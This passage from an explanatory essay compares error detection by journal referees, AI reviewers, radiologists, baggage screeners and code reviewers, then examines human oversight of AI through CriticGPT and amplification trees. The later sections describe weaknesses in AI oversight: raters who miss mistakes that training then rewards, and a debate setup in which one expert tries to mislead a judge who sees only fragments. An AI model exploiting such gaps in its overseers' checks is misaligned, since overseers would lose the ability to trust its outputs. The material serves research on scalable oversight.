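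Hoaxers also don't choose at random, and the grievance-studies team learned from its rejections. Al-Gharbi quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who was reminded of a story in which schoolchildren program a computer to do their homework and have to master the subject to do so. *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* similarly concludes that the distinction between a hoax and a serious paper gradually became less clear. The success of the later papers therefore shows what three clever people can get published after months of practice, but it is weak evidence of how often referees accept an ordinary bad paper.

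A doctor who picks an article from a journal wants to know how reliable reviewers are on average, because most authors aren't trying to deceive anyone. An editor worried about another fraud like Diederik Stapel's should care more about how reviewers perform in the worst case.

Planted-error experiments measure reviewers' average performance much better than hoaxes do, because the numbers of errors and reviewers are known and the samples are far larger. With roughly 500 reviewers, the BMJ's figure of 29% for its first training paper has a 95% interval of about 27% to 31%, compared with 18% to 57% for the hoaxers' 20 papers. The BMJ interval accounts only for chance in which reviewers took part. A different paper or set of errors could have changed the result by much more. The experiments provide little evidence about the worst case, because nobody repeatedly revised the errors until reviewers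 stopped noticing them.

The main weakness of planted-error studies as a guide to ordinary reviewing is that their test papers contain so many errors. In the BMJ's first experiment, 84% of reviewers reported at least one of the eight planted weaknesses, which could be enough to stop a bad paper, but they had eight chances to find one. On average they caught each weakness only about a quarter of the time, so if a paper had just one flaw of that kind, about three reviewers in four would miss it.

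## How much do more reviewers and AI reviewers add?

If three reviewers in four would miss a paper's only serious flaw, the obvious remedy is to add reviewers, since only one has to notice it. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. This also applies to AI reviewers, which have made extra readings very cheap.

### Three reviewers or ten

Suppose each reviewer has a chance p of finding an error, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. Each misses the error with probability 1 − p, so n reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

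1 − (1 − p)^n

The pooled detection rate is the share of errors that at least one reviewer finds. At the BMJ's rate of 29% per reviewer, three reviewers together would find 1 − 0.71^3 = 64% of the major errors, and ten would find 97%.

This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes every error has the same 29% chance of being found by a reviewer. Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with a 50% chance of being found, and half are hard, with a 7.4% chance. A single reviewer still finds about 29% on average, but extra reviewers add less.

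| Reviewers | All errors equally hard to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |

Extra reviewers mostly find the easy errors again. Three reviewers together find 88% of the easy errors but only 21% of the hard ones. A journal would need about 35 reviewers, not ten, to find 97% of all the errors. If some errors are ones that no reviewer would recognise, adding more reviewers will never find them all.

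The BMJ's experiments look more like the right-hand column, since reviewers caught biased randomisation most often and rarely noticed problems in tables. Differences in skill between reviewers matter less than errors that strong and weak reviewers alike tend to miss. If a journal picks reviewers at random and they work separately, the strong ones make up for the weak ones, and the average pooled rate stays the same.

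We can look for such shared blind spots by comparing two reviewers' reports. If all errors are equally hard to find, the second reviewer will find 29% of the errors the first found. In the half-and-half case, the second reviewer will find 45% of them, because most of the errors the first reviewer found were easy.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) split the published reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, into single criticisms. About 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. This low overlap means that a second reviewer adds many new criticisms, but not necessarily that they catch more mistakes. Many of the criticisms were suggestions or requests, and two reviewers can easily make different suggestions about a paper while overlooking the same mistake.

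### AI reviewers and planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing services. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a service called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, all the systems found 93.

These scores partly reflect how hard Litvak chose to make the errors. The models found nearly everything in the first version of the test, so Litvak wrote subtler errors, some by deleting text instead of changing it. An AI model did the marking, and Litvak only spot-checked the 100 errors.

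In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test of twelve AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made three faulty copies of each paper and planted 357 errors in total, usually four per copy: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so its copies had only the other three. Some errors were subtle, some clear and some blatant.

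The table compares the two strongest systems. Skepthical, which the team built, combines models from three companies and uses software to check calculations. The other system is GPT-5.5 alone, with long instructions on what to check.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
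| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to see that an author has misreported it. In astrophysics, the ten more capable systems caught on average only 24% of citation errors even when the text reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Skepthical did better because its design forces it to download and read the cited papers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could also download them but never did. In machine learning, the models spotted many of the errors, apparently from memory of the literature.

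Blatant errors were usually easier to find than subtle ones, but they weren't always more serious. Among the general errors, the AI reviewers found typos and repeated words more often than mismatches between a paper's methods and its results. A reviewer good at spotting small mistakes may therefore still miss a serious one.

### Wrong objections

Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review a clean copy of every paper, so they could count false objections, which the BMJ's experiments could not do. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were false. Skepthical's rates were 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning, and GPT-5.5's were 3% and 13%. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems.

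The share of comments that authors would find unhelpful is probably higher than these rates. An AI model first filtered out tentative objections, and the team counted a remaining objection as false only if it was clearly wrong.

Pushing a system to find more errors can produce more false alarms. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as Skepthical, but its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 17%.

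Human experts were harsher judges in a study by Kim and colleagues, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews. They judged 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms wrong or unclear, compared with 16% and 18% for two other models. The figure was 8% for the human reviewer they considered the best on each paper and 21% for the worst. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more important than the best human reviewer's, so being wrong more often did not make their reviews worse overall.

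### Why the scores differ so much

An earlier test produced much lower scores. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) made 713 faulty versions of machine-learning papers, each with one error meant to invalidate a main claim. The best of five models, GPT-5, found 39% of the errors, even though it was allowed to point to ten passages in each paper.

The jump from 39% to 71% or 81% in about a year is not a reliable measure of progress, because the FLAWS errors were selected to be hard to find, which lowers scores. Two AI models, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the errors. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if the model that wrote it rated it as too easy or could find it again. These and other checks left only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's.

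In two studies, more specific instructions also roughly doubled the share of errors that AI reviewers found. When Zubeldia and colleagues just asked Claude Code for a referee report, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With long instructions on what to check and how, it found 61%. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models that anyone can download, and they found 12% of 145 planted errors. Telling them to cross-check the paper's claims against its results and figures raised this to 22%.

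Smaller models also tend to find fewer errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a smaller model specifically for reviewing. It found 27% of the logical errors in another test, while the best rival system found 21%.

For these reasons, GPT-5.5's 71% and the BMJ's 29% don't show that GPT-5.5 is more than twice as good as a human referee. None of these tests gave the same faulty papers to human referees. GPT-5.5 also made about 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers, far more than a referee would normally write, and a longer list is more likely to include a planted error.

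The strongest models in these tests were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Both companies have since released better models, so today's best AI reviewers would probably find more errors.

### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors?

Pooling the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking raised the number of errors found from 71 out of 100, the best single system's result, to 93. The gain would have been larger if the systems' misses were unrelated. In that case, the chance that all eleven would miss a given error would be the product of their miss rates (0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 and so on), or about one in 6,500. All eleven missed seven of the 100 errors.

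Some of these systems were versions of the same model, so we expect them to have similar weaknesses. Litvak also ran the same models on the papers three times and got nothing new from the repeats, which is a bad sign for any plan to use many copies of one reviewer.

A different kind of reviewer, the commercial service Refine.ink, was more useful. It found only 57 errors, fewer than several of the language models, but it found more of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 a paper.

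*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with six models from different companies. Each model found between 33% and 72% of the planted errors, and together they found 83%, whereas the formula predicts 99%. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because some of the "errors" that every model missed may not have been errors. When the team checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, it judged only 33 to be clearly valid.

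Zubeldia and colleagues measured the overlap directly in astrophysics. The correlation between Skepthical's detections and Claude Code's was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they found exactly the same errors. If two reviewers have detection rates p and q and a correlation of r, the chance that both miss an error is

(1 − p)(1 − q) + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Skepthical found 71% of the errors and Claude Code 61%. If their results were uncorrelated, together they would find 89%, but a correlation of 0.27 lowers this to about 83%. The correlation was close to zero for wrong numbers and citation errors, perhaps because the two systems worked differently. Claude Code wrote programs to check the arithmetic, while Skepthical read the cited papers. By the same calculation, together they would find about 98% of the wrong numbers and 60% of the citation errors.

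AI reviewers also repeat one another on real papers. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. For two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms, about half as many as the average human review contained, and a larger share of pairs will match when the lists are short. List length accounts for roughly a factor of two in this sixfold gap.

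Pooling reviews collects the bad comments as well as the good ones. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on Litvak's ten papers, so an editor who used them all would receive about 364 comments per paper to learn of nine planted errors. Many of the comments would be duplicates and some would be about real flaws in the original papers, but somebody would have to sort through them all. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

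### Noticing what isn't there

The seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. Litvak removed two things from one paper: information about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and a statement that they had reported every measure, experimental manipulation and exclusion. Without that information, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

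A careful reader can often find a wrong number because it conflicts with another number on the page. To notice a missing sentence, the reader has to know what a complete paper would contain. AI models may miss omissions even when they have the original to compare against. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models received both a full document and a shortened copy and were still bad at identifying what was gone.

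Some of these deletions may be unfair tests, because an honest paper can also lack a statement that its authors reported every measure. A reviewer can ask for the statement but can't conclude from its absence that anything is wrong. Other deletions did more obvious damage. Litvak removed a statistical step that one paper's method required, and another paper's explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

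AI reviewers also claim that something is missing when the paper contains it. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues left 260 comments about specific weaknesses in the AI reviews, and 37 of these were about this mistake. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included a procedure for doing so, with its own equation. Telling AI reviewers to look harder for omissions might therefore produce more of these false alarms.

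Human referees may not be much better at noticing what a paper leaves out. When seven journals emailed their reviewers a list of ten items that authors often leave out, the published papers were hardly more complete than before.

### People and AI together

An AI reviewer can still be a useful addition to a human panel. Kim and colleagues found that no human reviewer of the paper had made about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. Some came from reading the authors' computer code, which one of the scientists admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. But three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so a journal that replaced its referees with AI would lose about half of the criticisms they make.

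In that study the people and the AI models worked separately. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested them working together. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers formed 103 teams of about three people. Each team had seven hours to reproduce some of the results of a published social science paper, look for errors in its data and computer code, and propose further checks.

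The organisers randomly divided the teams into three groups. The first could not use AI, the second could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, and the third had to let ChatGPT lead. People in the third group could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
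| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because ChatGPT drew people's attention to small problems, or because they trusted it to find the large ones. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that researchers without AI may have tried harder because they felt more responsible for the result or wanted to show what people can do.

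The AI-led results are badly out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The AI-assisted teams' lower score could be a more lasting problem if it comes from how people behave when they have help. A better model would miss fewer errors, but people might also check its work less.

The experiment also gives reason not to rely on extra people and time. On average, a team missed about 85% of the known errors in its paper, despite having several members, most of a working day and full access to the data and code. However, the teams had other tasks to finish, and the members of each team worked together, so they were not the independent reviewers that the pooling formula assumes.

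### Who should see the AI's report?

In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, Gans (2026) argues that when a journal has two reviewers and an AI-generated report on a paper, showing the report to only one reviewer can be better than showing it to both or neither. The report may improve a reviewer's work, but if both reviewers read it, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate the same issues and overlook the same things. The second review then tells the editor little that the first didn't.

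In this made-up example, showing a reviewer the AI report helps. The report lists half of a paper's errors, and the editor reads it whether or not the reviewer does. The reviewer finds 30% of the remaining errors without the report and 40% with it, because the report lets them skip some routine checks.

| Who sees the report | Errors the editor learns about |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 76% |
| One reviewer | 79% |
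| Both, if they then find the same errors | 70% |
| Both, if they find errors independently | 82% |

With these numbers, showing the report to both reviewers is best if it doesn't make them think alike and worst if it does. Showing it to one reviewer is a safe compromise, but only slightly better than showing it to neither. If the report makes reviewers less thorough, as ChatGPT may have done in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the editor should not show it to either.

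UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Fighting Fire with Fire* describes a model in which an AI reviewer can help even if it is less reliable than a human, because it gives people more time for the difficult parts of a paper. The paper also warns that badly designed systems could cause shared errors and false confidence.

Journals could test these ideas on their own submissions without knowing how good each paper is. Gans proposes that they randomly choose which reviewers receive the AI report, then compare how much two reviewers disagree when neither, one or both have seen it.

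But many reviewers may already be using AI privately. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans describes receiving five referee reports on a single paper and running a suspicious one through the AI detector Pangram. AI turned out to have written all of that report, all of a second and most of a third. If reviewers already consult similar tools, an official AI report from the journal could make their reviews more varied by replacing some of that private use. A journal that gives its report to only one reviewer also can't assume that the other is working without AI.

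## Do experts who check code, scans and AI answers miss as much?

Journal referees judge a paper's importance and advise its authors, as well as looking for mistakes. Radiologists and airport baggage screeners have a narrower job: they look at an image and report anything dangerous. Software developers do something similar when they check a colleague's code for bugs. These checkers are paid, and each item they check is small, so we might expect them to miss much less than referees do. Expert readers of breast scans do miss less, but their results get much worse when cancers are rare.

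### Security holes in a small web application

Researchers tested how well developers spot security flaws by hiring 30 of them to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker send commands to the database through the application's input. Others let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, or make that browser send requests the visitor didn't intend.

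None of the 30 developers found all seven flaws. This sounds worse than it is, because a developer with a 50% chance of spotting each flaw would find all seven only once in 128 attempts. If the chance were 70%, each developer would have about an 8% chance of finding all seven, and there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 30 did. So the developers' average was probably below 70%, unless one flaw was so well hidden that hardly anybody could have found it.

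More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some may have been quicker to report a problem rather than better at telling dangerous code from safe code.

In another experiment, developers reviewed code that didn't properly check what users typed into it. The researchers then told those who had missed the problem that it was there. Many found it on the second try, so they must have had the knowledge but not used it. Another 60 still couldn't find it, and more time or care would probably not have helped them much. The experiments with journal referees couldn't separate these two groups, because the referees never got a hint and a second try.

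### Looking without seeing

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) didn't notice it, and an eye tracker showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

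The gorilla experiment shows that an expert searching for one thing can look straight at something else, large and strange, and not notice it. It is poor evidence of how many tumours radiologists miss, because spotting gorillas is not part of their job. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such studies, also covers experiments in which the unexpected object mattered medically, such as a large breast mass.

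According to the review, noticing one abnormality can also make radiologists less likely to notice others. Greenhalgh chose to stop listing a paper's errors after finding three fatal ones, but a radiologist may overlook further abnormalities unintentionally.

### When flaws are rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested how well people find rare targets by having volunteers search simulated X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

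Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed more cancers when the same breast scans were read in a setting with the usual small share of cancers than in one with many more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an even larger difference among players of an airport-screening game.

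| Who searched | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated baggage | 7% (in half of the images) | 30% (in 1% of the images) |
| Experts, breast scans | 12% (cancers made common for the test) | 30% (normal clinical work) |
| Players of a screening game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

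The game compares different objects, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise. The breast scans don't have this problem because the cancers were the same in the clinic and the test, though the two may have differed in other ways. At their worst, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers, while the BMJ's referees missed about 70% of the major errors.

Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may give up sooner when they rarely find anything, or want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some get so used to pressing the "nothing there" button that they press it by mistake. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect in some easy searches but not in harder ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people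 for *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and mainly blame wandering attention.

A checker's overall accuracy can hide how many flaws they miss. If one item in 100 is flawed, somebody who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A checker who misses 30% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm is right 99.7% of the time, so the two look almost equally good.

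The test papers in the planted-error experiments at medical journals had at least eight errors each, and a reviewer who has just found two mistakes has good reason to look for a third. If the rare-target effect applies to reading as well as to looking at images, reviewers would do worse on a pile of mostly sound papers than those experiments suggest. This is only a guess, because reading a paper for two hours is very different from glancing at a suitcase.

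### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports can make targets less rare with threat image projection, a system that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the fakes. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. The system also records each screener's score, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score too low.

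*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of these scores from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million fake threats. The scores predicted how well screeners did when undercover testers tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener had to see about 100 fake threats to get a reasonably consistent score, provided they weren't too easy. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags at this airport, so a screener would have to inspect about 3,400 bags to see that many.

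This is good evidence that the fake threats measure a real skill. The study didn't compare these screeners with a group that never saw fakes, so it doesn't show whether the fakes improve that skill.

In laboratory experiments, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This remedy also produced more false alarms. Adding a second searcher helped little because, as Chen and Howe explain, both people tended to miss the same targets.

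In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to the airport system, adding trials with known targets to a search for rare letters. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without the added trials and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

But the benefit depended on what the inserted targets looked like. When students had to watch for both a T and an O but all the inserted targets were of one kind, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that the inserted targets made people look first at similar shapes but didn't make them examine more of the letters on the screen, which may explain why. An airport that inserted only guns and knives might therefore do little to help its screeners find bombs.

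The eye tracker also recorded whether students had looked at the targets they missed. Without the inserted targets, students missed 32% of the letters. They had looked directly at more than four in ten of the letters they missed, so a more thorough search would not have prevented those misses.

Chen and Howe compared inserting extra scans with known tumours against double reading, the system used for breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every scan and a third settles disagreements. Having only one person read each scan would free time for many extra scans. The experiment used blurry discs in place of tumours, and the extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They could tell targets from harmless shapes about as well as with double reading, and Chen and Howe advised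 against trying the method in a clinic.

They measured this ability with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which separates skill from a readiness to raise alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A checker who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly objects to 3% of sound items has a d′ of about 2.4. A second checker who catches 80% and wrongly objects to about 6% has the same d′, so the two are equally skilled and the second is more suspicious.

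When flaws are rare, the extra suspicion mostly adds false accusations. Among 10,000 items with 100 flaws, the second checker would catch ten more flaws but make about 290 more false accusations. That may be acceptable if the flaw is a bomb, but perhaps not if somebody has to investigate every objection at length.

The evidence that bursts of frequent targets help is a little better for professionals. Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cells for cervical cancer, in which these bursts improved d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets.

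### Bugs planted in AI-written code

AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so if a rater overlooks a mistake, the training may reward it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this problem at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review it.

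The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item, which was usually a short piece of code. Even so, they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than ChatGPT did. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught even more than ChatGPT.

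The team asked the contractors who planted the bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. This removed many of the bugs that were easiest for AI, so if anything it should have favored the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think the humans did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, and some bugs were hard to find.

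The AI critics raised many more false alarms than people working without AI, including bugs that didn't exist and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They raised fewer false alarms than it did, though still more than people working without it. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, which may explain why they caught no more bugs than it did.

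These teams did better than the researchers in Brodeur and colleagues' reproduction experiment. Those researchers found fewer major errors when they had ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's contractors received a list of suspected bugs, while the researchers had to decide what to ask ChatGPT and when to trust its answers.

OpenAI also ran the critic on answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases decided that it deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, this happened only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse on average, so the comparison exaggerates how much the criticism helped people notice errors in a given answer.

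CriticGPT is now an old system, but even a stronger critic can miss an error if nothing in the code reveals it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. Some functions broke a rule from outside programming. One called for aircraft maintenance only after both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, when either should have been enough. The AI reviewers found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and how obscure the rule was. Each experiment used only five functions, so the results are very rough. A human programmer who didn't know the maintenance rule would have had the same difficulty, because the code runs normally.

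Running code can expose bugs that a reader overlooks. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked on programming problems with AI-generated code, some of which contained planted bugs such as a changed number or operator. About 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. This isn't a detection rate, because some sessions may have had no planted bug, and a student could succeed without spotting the bug by reading. Students can run a program and see that the answer is wrong, which referees can't do with a manuscript. But OpenAI's contractors could also run their code, and they still missed many bugs that the AI critics caught.

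## What would a human overseer in an amplification tree do?

Some AI answers, such as a plan for a city's transport system, may be too long and technical for one person to check, unlike the short pieces of code that OpenAI's contractors reviewed. Iterated amplification would divide such work into questions that a person can answer quickly. In the few experiments with people, overseers who saw only one step of an argument could sometimes tell true claims from false ones, but they often did not notice missing evidence.

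### One round of training

The method comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person receives a question, asks an AI model smaller questions, and combines the model's answers to answer the original question. The model then learns to give that answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions.

Training a model takes far more examples than a person could provide this way, so a second model learns to imitate the person. Four processes run side by side:

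1. The person answers some questions with the first model's help, and software records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. The second model learns to predict these decisions.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
4. The first model learns to give the same answers without help.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer parts of slightly harder questions.

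Christiano and colleagues tried this on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way many times. To find its position after 12 shuffles, you can ask where it is after six, and then where an item in that position ends up after another six. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program did the person's job in all five puzzles, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real problems.

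The fourth step has since become easy. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, it's now cheap to reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs. But a faithful copy will also repeat the original's mistakes.

### Copies of one person

Paul Christiano calls the ideal version of this arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

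*Factored Cognition*, a web page by Ought, a research organisation that has tested these ideas, describes a setup in which each person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants who are fast copies of that person. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, one question can use 10,101 quarter-hours of thought, or about 2,500 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work, but nobody spends more than 15 minutes on it or needs to understand the whole problem.

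A real system would have a limited number of levels, and AI imitations of the person would fill nearly all the places in the tree. Christiano isn't sure that even good imitations would keep to the person's judgement. Anything that reliably makes the person answer wrongly would also make an accurate imitation answer wrongly.

### Splitting up a clinical trial

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses medical research as an example in its textbook. One AI model finds the relevant studies, another summarises them, and experts use the summaries to decide on treatments. The experts therefore rely on someone else to catch bad studies.

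Suppose one of these studies reports that a drug relieved migraine in 200 patients. The overseer at the top of the tree has to answer "Does this trial support its conclusion?" The overseer splits this into three questions and gives each to a different overseer, who sees only the material for that question.

| Question | What the overseer sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could a doctor influence which treatment a patient got? | The paragraph on randomisation | Yes, because one coin toss at midnight decided the treatment of everyone who arrived the next day |
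| Is the arithmetic right? | The table of results | Yes |
| Do the cited papers say what the authors claim? | Five sentences and the abstracts they cite | Yes |

The coin toss is the planted error from the migraine experiment. The top overseer can reject the trial's conclusion from the first answer alone. Many journal referees missed biased randomisation when they had a whole paper to judge, but this overseer has one paragraph to read and one thing to look for.

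Much of this success comes from how the question was asked. If the top overseer had only asked whether the randomisation was sound, the overseer reading the paragraph would have had to work out alone why the coin toss is a problem. Whoever splits up the question needs to know what usually goes wrong in trials.

Now suppose that, according to the paper's paragraph on randomisation, 100 patients got the drug and 100 got a placebo, but the table of results covers only 84 and 96. The percentages in the table are correct, so the second overseer approves the table. Nobody asks what happened to the other 20 patients. If most of the 16 missing from the drug group left because their headaches got worse, the drug may not work. The top overseer could notice the gap if the answers include the numbers, but not if they are just "yes".

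The tree could compare every passage with every other. A paper with 50 passages has 1,225 pairs, which is a lot for people but not for AI copies. Some contradictions only appear when you compare three passages together, and the same paper has 19,600 sets of three. Nearly all of these comparisons would find nothing, and people who search for rare targets tend to miss them.

Missing statements are a different problem. A paper might report the one outcome out of ten that improved and never say which outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. All three overseers could answer their questions correctly without noticing. An overseer could easily ask whether each of the 50 passages names the chosen outcome, and conclude from 50 noes that the paper doesn't, but would have to think of the question first. AI reviewers given the whole paper also tend to miss deletions.

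### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018 Ought asked 103 programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. They worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, but many of the 40 puzzles got only a few turns, so we can't work out how much the relay slowed people down. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end.

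Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a design much closer to an amplification tree than a relay is, since players in a relay can read everything that came before. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to both experts, and a new judge decided whose reply to believe, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could say anything they liked as long as they didn't misquote the review.

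Ought couldn't show that this worked reliably. Skilled judges still misread questions and texts, and the trees became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions and still had no answer after more than two months. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore. That makes it possible to finish, but the judges no longer check the other branches.

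In the next experiment, Ought (2020) prepared the arguments in advance. One person read a Roger Ebert film review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotes from the review. Another person added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges assessed each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

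| What the judges assessed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The last row's apparent success at keeping out false claims depends on the rule for combining judgements. Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and picked a different one for each row. In the last row, one very sceptical judge on any step was usually enough to reject a claim. With a more lenient rule, the judges accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones, a difference chance could easily explain.

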